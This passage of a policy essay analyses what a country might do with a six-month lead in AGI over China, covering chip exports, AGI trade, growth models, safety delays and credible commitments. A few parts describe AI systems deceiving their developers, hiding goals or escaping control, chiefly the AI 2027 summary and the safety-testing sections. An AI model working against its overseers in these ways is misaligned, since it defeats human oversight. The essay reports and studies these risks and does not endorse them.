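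Beijing didn't want to buy much. In August it let in the first H200s for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Three months later the United States tightened the rules on data centres outside the mainland.

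By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. At the rate assumed earlier for a leader's fleet, they could run about 1.2 million instances of an AGI. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company didn't explain why.

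This is probably the best evidence on whether a follower would accept dependence, and it suggests that China wouldn't. Although China was months behind and short of computing power, it still held back hundreds of thousands of chips. It may also have wanted to protect Huawei's chip sales or hold out for Nvidia's newer models, and AGI would be much more valuable than an ageing chip.

Chinese companies willingly depended on an American supplier of AI chips until the American government cut them off. Chan reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese suppliers had taken nearly 41% of it by 2025. Anyone who now offers Beijing a long-term supply of AGI has to explain why the American government wouldn't cut that off too.

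### What the leader stands to lose

Suppose China still needs six months to reach AGI, four of them because it is short of compute. If imported chips doubled its compute, those four months would become two, and the American lead would shrink from six months to four. The money would hardly make up for this, since a quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion is $600 million, less than Anthropic alone was spending on compute in a week.

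CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the purpose of chip controls is to keep China from AGI, and that the total number of chips in China matters less than whether it can gather enough for one leading laboratory. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips. The Hong Kong stockpile is six times that, although the leading laboratories now use bigger clusters and better chips.

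The case for selling chips is that refusing to sell them helps the Chinese chip industry. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, thinks withholding chips speeds up Chinese self-reliance and will leave Washington with less leverage in future negotiations. Chan agrees that export controls may strengthen Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term, but says they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term. Graylin's view might be a reasonable basis for trade policy over the next decade, but a country with AGI and a six-month lead should keep its chips because it would care mainly about the next six months.

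Metered access would help China's programme less, as long as the leader could keep Chinese researchers from using it to build AI. That would be difficult, because much AI research is ordinary programming. A request to make a large calculation run faster on 1,000 chips could come from a weather service or from a laboratory training China's AGI. If the leader refused all such requests, it would turn away many honest customers. Selling medicines and other finished products would give away much less of the lead, but China could buy them and carry on with its own programme, so the sales would do little to persuade it to hold back.

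If the United States led, it might also share AGI without deciding to. The companies that built it would want to sell it, and some customers in friendly countries would resell access to customers in China. Chips already reach China this way. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling into China.

### Competing with a free product

Chinese open-weight models make American AI harder to use as a bargaining chip. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies large and small were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. Their examples, according to The Record, included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models would take years. They wanted to keep Chinese models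 out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative.

These companies could buy the best American models but often decided they didn't need them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive has described as fast, capable and inexpensive. According to Graylin, the Chinese models released in early 2026 cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones. An American seller, whether it wants money or restraint in return, can therefore ask only for what its model adds over a free one that is a few months older.

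Amodei's coalition would have this problem with every country it hoped to recruit, because it would be offering AI with political conditions to governments that could download a slightly weaker model without them. Graylin says Chinese open models are already becoming the standard base for national AI projects in much of the developing world, and Chan says Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services there.

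The United States would still have computing power to offer. Free weights are of limited use to a country with few chips, and an AGI might need far more hardware per instance than today's models do. A coalition that could lend a poor country 100,000 AGI instances for its hospitals and schools would be attractive even if the weights of a similar model were free. China might also stop publishing weights as its models approached AGI, and the United States could then be the only supplier for a while. But Amodei's plan aims to isolate China, which would require winning over most of the world, and a few months as the only supplier is a short time to do that.

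### Terms that suit both sides

Graylin compares the commercial side of AI to a stag hunt. In this game two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for a month, or each can catch hares alone and eat for a week. If one goes after the stag while the other chases hares, the first gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the other will turn up with probability p should go for the stag if:

p × 30 days > 7 days

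A 24% chance is enough. In a stag hunt, neither hunter gains by deserting the other, so they mainly need to talk beforehand. Graylin thinks national security is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating while the other keeps its word.

Trade in medicines made with AGI fits the stag hunt fairly well. China would get the cures, American companies would get the revenue, and neither side would gain much by backing out. A deal in which China stops training its own AGI in return for American AGI services looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. China would do best if it took the services and kept training in secret, while the United States would do best if China dismantled its programme and then had to pay whatever the United States charged as the only supplier.

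The two countries could risk less by trading one month at a time, with the United States providing services for June in return for a verified freeze in June. China could also keep its chips and engineers ready, so that a cutoff would set it back less. By the formula above, it could accept a 50% chance of a cutoff if it could restart in one year instead of two. But if China could restart quickly, the freeze would be only a pause, and the United States would have to keep providing services to extend it.

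A supplier is also less likely to cut off a customer that can retaliate. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, cars and missiles. It restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, and in May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. By July the two governments had agreed to ease both restrictions. If China could still threaten to withhold rare earths, it would have some protection against an AGI cutoff and might accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. For that protection to last, the United States would have to remain dependent on Chinese metals, and successive administrations have tried to reduce that dependence.

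Both countries could gain from a deal if the lead were long, each could hurt the other by breaking the deal, and the leader sold services instead of chips or weights. With a six-month lead, the most likely result is ordinary trade in AGI products while China continues to build its own AGI.

### China as the seller

If China reached AGI first and its laboratories kept publishing their models' weights, it would be giving the model away. Graylin expects American models to quickly absorb most Chinese advances this way, so Chinese laboratories would in effect be doing development work for their American competitors. China would gain prestige and influence abroad but couldn't demand anything in exchange for the model.

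A Chinese government that wanted to bargain would therefore keep the weights and sell access. The US government would almost certainly refuse to depend on that access. Congress told small telephone companies in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment, and the House chairs already object to Chinese models running on American machines, even though this is much safer for the user than sending data to Beijing. American companies might still buy access unless the US government stopped them.

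China would have more success with a swap. It would have the better model but too few chips, while the United States would have plenty, so Beijing could offer access to its AGI in return for an end to American chip controls. But the United States would probably expect to build its own AGI within months, and by accepting it would give up its main remaining advantage to get AGI slightly sooner.

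## Growing the economy instead

The leader could also leave its rival alone and grow its own economy. The last item on Gwern's list is a year of economic growth above 10%. Companies would start pursuing this growth without waiting for government orders, and if the United States led, China would have no attack to retaliate against.

The gain is easy to work out. If the American economy grew by 10% in that year instead of its usual 2%, it would end the year larger than it would otherwise have been by a factor of:

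1.10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.08

That extra 8% is worth about $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what the United States spends on its armed forces. With a six-month lead, the gain would be a little under 4%.

The United States would keep the extra output, but it would stop pulling ahead once China also had AGI and grew at the same rate. By official figures, China has lately grown by about 5% a year and the United States by 2% to 3%, so an 8% gain in output would undo roughly three years of Chinese catching up. That gain would be valuable, but it wouldn't give the United States permanent power over China.

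### Growth that keeps accelerating

This sum assumes that growth jumps to a new rate and stays there. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if growth instead got faster every year, one country might become so much larger than all the others that it dominated them without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

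A country today can build more machines, but it can't build more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could do both. It would spend part of its output on extra labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. In Davidson's simplest version, a country's growth rate is k × Y, where Y is the size of its economy and k is a constant. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. If it starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is:

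Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

If one economy starts at 1 and another at 0.5, and k is 0.05, the first initially grows at 5% a year and the second at 2.5%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| 18 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11.00 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite after 20 years, so real limits would have to slow its growth before then. With ordinary steady growth at equal rates, the larger economy would have stayed twice the size of the smaller one.

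Both countries in this example have AGI from the start, and the larger one pulls away because of its size. The effect of being first is easier to see with two economies of size 1, where one begins accelerating six months before the other, which doesn't grow until then. Eighteen years after the second economy starts, the first is only a third larger, but a year later it is twice as large. A short head start could therefore eventually decide the contest, but the leader would have to wait nearly two decades unless growth began much faster than 5%.

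The formula may not even favour the United States. The American economy is roughly one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, but China's is larger when adjusted for its lower prices.

### Trade, chips and copying

One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc should grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader first needs more than half of world output. He thinks AGI could get the United States there, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. Britain's rise took generations, but the United States and its allies together already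 produce more than half of world output.

A country that wanted to outgrow the others would also have to manage without trading with them. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and American engineers would need years to reproduce its know-how. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before the cut, it would still have more than half afterwards, and it could threaten to stop trading to get better terms. He considers a gradual withdrawal from trade more likely.

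The faster the economy is already growing, the less painful a break would be. An economy that doubles every year would recover from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months, while one growing at 10% a year would take more than 11 years. No president would choose such a long recovery, so the threat would become believable only once growth was far above Gwern's 10%.

Another objection is that the winners might turn on each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first group. Davidson doesn't think this problem would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away, or an alliance held together by a shared belief such as democracy.

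He takes copying much more seriously. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others, has helped countries such as Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades at a time, because they could adopt inventions that others had paid for. A leader with AGI would have to make its discoveries itself, while its rivals could buy its products and take them apart, and could distil its models by training their own on the outputs.

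Trade would also put much of the new technology in other countries from the beginning. AGI supplies thinking, which is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and skilled manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson's example is an American system that tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and where they would build the next generation of robots. If several American companies competed to offer this service, the German factory might keep most of the profit.

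Washington could forbid such sales to increase the American share of the world economy, but this would make the United States poorer in the short run. Its own companies would object, and so probably would many voters, who might see no reason to impoverish friendly democracies. Davidson can imagine the effort being made by a small faction that has seized power in the United States, or by an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's chip export controls. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make one.

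Even then, the leader might not stay ahead. Technology may eventually reach its limits, and other countries would catch up once the leader stopped growing. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But a country can't do this in six months, if that is all the lead it has.

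The plan also becomes less peaceful as it becomes more ambitious. Davidson deliberately leaves out intervention by force from other countries, but Burdette and Demelash found that expecting explosive growth makes a state more likely to attack. China might tolerate an America that was 8% richer, but it would have much more to fear from an America that was openly cutting it off from technology to reduce it to a tiny share of the world economy.

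### Whether copying would be too slow

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, told Davidson that technology would spread to rivals too slowly to matter. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AGI sped up progress in the leading country 100 times, its rivals would still need months to understand and copy a new product, by which time it would be obsolete. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the human researchers who could talk to a spy or take a job with a competitor.

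Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo replied that this would be true only if both sides had equally good AI, and he was thinking of a period when only one side had superintelligence. At 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone else with such a lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

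Davidson accepted much of this. He estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. But he expected software progress to slow eventually, and the followers would then soon have AI that was nearly as good. If the leader still needed years to build its robots and factories, the followers would have time to catch up.

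They therefore disagree mainly about how fast a country could multiply its machines. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's productive equipment and the other countries' stock stays the same. To own half of the total, the leader has to triple its stock, which takes about 1.6 doublings. To do that in six months, it would have to double its stock every 3.8 months. Davidson has estimated that after AGI, equipment would take about a year to double, and at that rate the leader would need 19 months. Kokotajlo thinks much faster doubling is possible, perhaps if the leader converted factories to make robots and paid for the factories by selling medicines, software and games to everyone else.

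Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and do business with the follower instead of the leader. Kokotajlo suggests that a superintelligent competitor could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts that this would save much time, because ASML built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, and some of the necessary knowledge exists only in its employees' heads. He thinks Kokotajlo's case is strongest if the leader also uses sabotage to stop anyone else from getting superintelligence for years, but the plan would then no longer be peaceful.

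Kokotajlo's argument works if the leader speeds up 100-fold while its rival stands still. AGI as most people define it might produce a much smaller speed-up. With the fivefold speed-up assumed earlier, the leader would be two and a half years ahead, and companies in many industries have recovered from being further behind.

### What the forecasts say

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the growth that AGI might bring. Sytsma compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous agents can replace them entirely, and ran 1,000 simulations of each from 2025 to 2045. Average growth was 1.8% a year with no further AI, 2.0% with AI as a tool and 5.8% with autonomous agents. A few extreme runs raised the last average, and the median was 4.6%.

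In the world of autonomous agents, a country's output is:

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ω × N)]^0.65

K is the economy's physical capital, A is its level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. Adding the leader's assumed fleet of agents, equivalent to about 17 million full-time employees, to some 160 million American workers would raise output by almost 7%, close to Gwern's 8%. If the fleet then grew 4.6-fold in a year, the increase would be about 29%.

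Those results are probably too high, because the formula lets an agent replace a person in any job, including building houses and caring for the sick. A government would also want many of its instances for research and defence. Sytsma's simulations mostly produce slower growth because they assume much smaller fleets. They leave out energy shortages, unemployment and AI systems that escape control, so even the slower growth may be optimistic. In most runs, the economy with agents took 10 to 15 years to get clearly ahead of the one with tools.

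Other forecasts are lower. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Obama, expects AI to raise American labour productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He contrasted this with the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. His forecast is for AI in general, so it may include little of the effect of AGI. The table shows how far ahead each rate would put the leader if its rival got no benefit from AI during the window.

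| Scenario | Growth with AI | Growth without | Gain in six months | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's productivity forecast | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Sytsma's average with agents | 5.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Gwern's year of growth | 10% | 2% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Output doubling every year | 100% | 2% | 40% | 96% |

The last row is the only one where the window changes the balance between the two countries much, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

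AGI could still be worth a lot to the country that has it, whatever the rival does. In Sytsma's growth model, getting agents that can multiply themselves a year earlier is worth about 60% of one year's output, counting the benefits until 2045. Getting them six months earlier would be worth around $8 trillion to the United States. Gains this large are a good economic reason to want AGI soon, provided it is safe, but they don't make it matter whether China has it too.

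### When a lead feeds on itself

A second RAND model asks how often a temporary lead turns into a lasting one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gave one of two economies a lead of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed both for 20 years, varying the assumptions over thousands of runs. When chips are plentiful and AI doesn't improve itself, the gap widens if:

learning × uptake > leakage × saturation

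Learning is how much a country improves its AI by using it, and uptake is how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. Leakage is the rate at which the technology gap closes as knowledge spreads, and saturation is the rate at which the gap in use closes. The lead keeps growing if learning times uptake is greater than leakage times saturation. In one example, learning and uptake are both 0.9 and leakage and saturation are both 0.2, so the products are 0.81 and 0.04 and the lead grows. In another, the products are 0.005 and about 0.06, and the follower catches up.

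The follower caught up in only about a fifth of runs, whether the lead lasted three months or two years. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the lead and how quickly investors moved their money, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer lead made these extreme gaps more common.

These percentages mostly reflect the model's assumptions, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. AI progress fed on itself in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and the range Sytsma chose for that variable produced this feedback in about five of every eight runs. Among the remaining runs, the follower caught up more than half the time. The model is more useful for showing what to watch, such as whether the leader's AI is speeding up its own improvement and whether the leader is spending its profits on more chips.

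Growing the economy also leaves the follower time to respond. Even with self-improving AI, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower began restricting the leader's supplies and chip production once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in about two thirds of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it. China could restrict rare earth supplies much earlier than that.

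### What AI has done to output so far

In the third quarter of 2026, American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small because American companies import roughly three quarters of what they are buying, including about 90% of the computers. Davidson's point about trade already applies, since much of the production behind the American AI boom takes place in Asia.

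Furman's estimate covers spending on AI but not any gains from using it at work, and he calls the signs of those gains "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on productivity growth appear small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

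We can't infer from any of this what AGI would do. Most companies barely use the AI they already have. In the July interview, Furman guessed that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use it well and were getting large gains, while some others had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. He expected most of the rest to learn eventually, even if the models never improved. But the delay matters to a country with a six-month lead. AGI might spread faster than today's models if it needs less training and supervision, although managers would still have to trust it, connect it to their systems and change how their staff work.

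### Turning output into power

Jacob Stokes of CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over what people around the world see and read;
- new military capabilities;
- AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape control on a large scale;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

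Growth alone covers only the first. It can pay for the third, but the government has to raise the money and factories have to deliver the weapons, which would probably take longer than the window. The last two could leave the leader weaker. If AGI put millions of Americans out of work within a year, the government might have to spend much of its new wealth on keeping the peace at home. Stokes recommends preparing programmes to cushion the shock.

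Stokes adds that AGI has to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. For office work this may be easy. At the price used earlier, an instance that runs all year would cost about $32,000 and work as many hours as four full-time employees, so each employee's worth of work would cost under $8,000. If AGI needed ten times as much computing power per word, that work would cost about $76,000, and many companies would keep their staff. For physical work, the leader would also need robots, which someone would have to build.

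### A follower with more factories

China makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods and the United States about 17%. In 2024 Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots, more than half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. China might therefore gain more from AGI than the United States, even if China developed it second.

In a hypothetical extreme case, output requires both design and production, and whichever a country has less of sets the limit. The United States can design 100 units a year and build 60, while China can design 60 and build 100, so each produces 60. AGI then makes design almost unlimited, first in the United States and six months later in China. American output stays at 60 until the country builds more factories, so the United States gains nothing from its six-month lead. Chinese output can rise by two thirds, to 100, as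 soon as AGI arrives there.

Real economies are more flexible. Americans earn most of their income from services such as software, finance and medicine, and AGI could improve many of these without a new factory. China has more than 700 million workers, so the same number of AGI instances would expand its workforce by a smaller percentage than America's. In RAND's growth formula, a given percentage increase in labour has the same percentage effect on output in every country, regardless of its factories. The real effect is probably somewhere between that formula and the bottleneck example, and closer to the bottleneck example in manufacturing.

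Chinese policy suits the follower's role fairly well. As Chan told Congress, Beijing aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide effort to put AI into robots, drones and vehicles, which many Chinese researchers also see as a route to AGI. If AGI turned out to be useful mainly as software for machines, China would have more machines to install it on.

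However, China might not use AGI better. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* agrees that Chinese industrial policy builds real productive capacity, but finds it unclear whether China is ahead in spreading AI through its economy. CFR, an American think tank, argues that the countries with the best models won't necessarily benefit most, because labour markets, public finances and people's readiness for change matter as much. China would also need customers for the extra goods, and many governments already complain that it exports too much.

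The United States could make up for some of its shortage of factories by working with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have the factories and engineers that American AGI would need. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, by pooling the demand and production of the United States and its partners. But those partners would expect a share of the profits and would learn how the new machines work, so the United States would share the growth and have less control over where the technology went next.

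A Chinese lead would be more worrying in this respect, because China would have both AGI and the factories. Davidson thinks a lead could raise China's share of world output above half, especially if superintelligence required an enormous industrial build-up. China's main shortage would be chips. With a chip fleet a tenth the size of America's, it could run 400,000 instances, equivalent to about 1.7 million full-time workers, a very small addition to its workforce. China would gain much more by using those instances to improve its factories and robots, but rebuilding production lines would take time, and the United States would probably have its own AGI before most of them were running.

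## Using the lead to slow down or to reassure the rival

A leader could also use its lead for safety, by delaying its next system while it tests the current one. Or it could try to convince its rival that it won't use AGI to crush them. Neither plan aims at dominance, and the leader could start both immediately, without new factories or China's consent.

### Months for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the leader can slow down to work on safety. He expects AI to improve itself so quickly that developers will have only months to decide whether they can trust systems far cleverer than they are. A country with a long enough lead could pause for six months to test such a system, and could move much of its compute from building stronger models to alignment, which means making AI reliably do what its developers intend. He would like a lead of about two years for this,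 and thinks a country only two months ahead would have no time for safety.

During the delay, researchers would try to catch the model deceiving them or helping with an attack, look inside it for signs of hidden goals, change its training and test it again. Moving compute to safety also slows the leader. If progress is proportional to compute, a leader that uses a third of its chips for safety needs nine months for work that would otherwise take six.

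AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has an ending in which the leader slows down. An American company is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when it finds signs that its best model is working against it. The company shuts the model down, goes back to an older one and brings in outside experts. They build successors that reason in writing, so that people can check their reasoning. Meanwhile the Chinese company catches up. The American company pulls ahead again because the government merges the country's AI projects, which raises the company's share of the world's AI compute from about 20% to 50%, against 10% for its rival. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how a country with more hardware might slow down for longer than its lead and still finish ahead.

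Dario Amodei (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development.

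*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

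| Delay | Length | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | 8% | 2% |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks | 23% or more | 6% or more |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 33% to 49% | 8% to 12% |
| Aschenbrenner's example | Six months | 100% | 25% |

A wait before using a new model costs less than its full length, because research continues with the older models. If the older models make research a times faster and the new one makes it b times faster, a wait of D days sets the leader back by:

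D × (1 − a ÷ b)

If the older models speed up work threefold and the new model speeds it up fivefold, a 90-day wait sets the leader back 36 days. But the rule would apply to every new generation, and three waits would add up to a delay of 108 days, well over half of a six-month lead.

### Whether the leader can afford it

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody, probably because of competition. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind other American companies, while a law would slow all of them. A law wouldn't slow Chinese companies, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can restrain China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

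RAND researchers have modelled the pressure not to slow down. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two equal countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 40. A country that speeds up alone has an 80% chance of being first, and an AGI built in haste costs both countries 20. These made-up numbers give each country the following results, on average:

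| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps a normal pace | 70 | 36 |
| Country speeds up | 72 | 50 |

Each country does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 50 when they could have had 70 by keeping a normal pace. If haste reduced each country's payoff by 30, a country that sped up alone would get only 64, and both could keep a normal pace as long as each expected the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the risks outweigh the benefit of being first.

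Neither country in this model starts with a lead. A country that is six months ahead can slow down for three months and still come first, which is a good reason to want a lead.

The more valuable the lead, the more the delay has to reduce risk to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the United States gets 80% of what is at stake while it alone has AGI and 50% afterwards. Over 20 years, giving up three months of a six-month lead lowers its average share from about 50.8% to 50.4%. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a disaster that destroys everything by about three quarters of a percentage point. If the delay instead meant giving up a permanent lead, it would have to remove a risk of at least 37.5%. People who expect the lead to be short should therefore be the most eager to use it for safety.

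But a delay by the leader doesn't make the follower's AGI safer or change when it arrives, and if the follower has rushed, that AGI may endanger everyone. The leader could help by sharing methods for testing and controlling models, or by using the time to build defences. Amodei hopes that good practice will spread through competition. He says that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies nearly always became more interested in it. This pressure would be weaker on Chinese laboratories, which mostly recruit from a different group of people.

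A few months may also be too short to make the next system safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, a 90-day wait might only confirm that nobody knows how to make the system safe. That would be useful for the leader to know, but it would then need a much longer delay, or mutual limits that each side could verify.

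### Why the rival may not believe a promise

Even a careful leader can frighten its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), by two researchers at the think tanks GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the United States could reassure other countries before it has a decisive advantage, so that a frightened rival doesn't attack first. The United States would have to show that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other countries' survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them.

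A promise not to dominate others becomes a credible commitment only if they believe it, usually because whoever made it could not break it or would suffer for doing so. Patell and Guest draw on work by the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that an expected shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

Suppose two countries divide something worth 100 in each of ten periods. If the follower fights now, before the leader has AGI, it can expect 40 a period after subtracting the losses from war, or 400 in all. Once the leader has AGI, the follower could win only 10 a period by fighting, so the leader has no reason to give it more than that. Even if the leader hands over the whole 100 in the first period, the follower can expect only 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 190, so it fights now.

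Both sides would do better with a deal than with a war. If the war wastes 20 a period, each side gets 40, so a steady split of 60 for the leader and 40 for the follower would leave the leader better off and the follower no worse off. The follower would even accept 34 in each later period if it got everything in the first. The follower fights because the leader could break any such promise once it had AGI.

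The outcome changes if the lead is short. If each period is a year and the follower gets its own AGI six months after the leader, the follower expects 10 a year for half a year and 40 a year for the remaining eight and a half, a total of 345. The leader has to give the follower only 55 in the first year to make peace as attractive as war. Some first-year offer will keep the peace if the lead lasts up to two years, but none will if it lasts longer. A leader with a temporary advantage can therefore keep the peace much more easily, as long as the follower agrees that the advantage is temporary.

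### Signals and guarantees

A state can make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too |
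| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research for years | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Valuable assets in the hands of a third party | The assets must be worth more than dominance |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to reassure the rival because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful state does, since it expects to dominate everyone later. Any such cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from sending the signal would also deter the peaceful one. Tying hands and reducible costs can work, but only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from dominating its rival.

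That condition is hard to meet because AGI shifts power so much. A $500 billion deposit might look enormous today but trivial to a country whose economy had doubled. Other countries punish a promise-breaker mainly by refusing to deal with it later, and a dominant country might not need them. American voters might not punish their government either if they thought breaking the promise had made them safer.

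Intentions can change as well. A president who means every word may lose the next election, or may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the follower, V what it would lose if the leader trampled it, and p the chance that a peaceful leader turns aggressive before it can act. The follower holds back only if:

p ≤ c ÷ V

If the follower would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can accept up to a 20% chance that the leader changes. If the chance of such a change is 10% each year, the cumulative chance is 19% after two years and 27% after three. A promise that is good enough for a follower expecting American AGI next year may therefore not be good enough for one expecting it in three years.

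A stronger approach would remove the option to attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that refused to help with it whoever gave the order. In theory this would completely reassure a rival that believed it, but there are several obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes them refuse.
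- The rival would have to confirm that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed.
- An AI system that helped only with ordinary science might still produce inventions that the army could use.
- A harmless system might help to design a dangerous successor. Training it to refuse would require goals that survived many generations of AI, and developers might then be unable to correct a mistake in them.

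### What the United States could do

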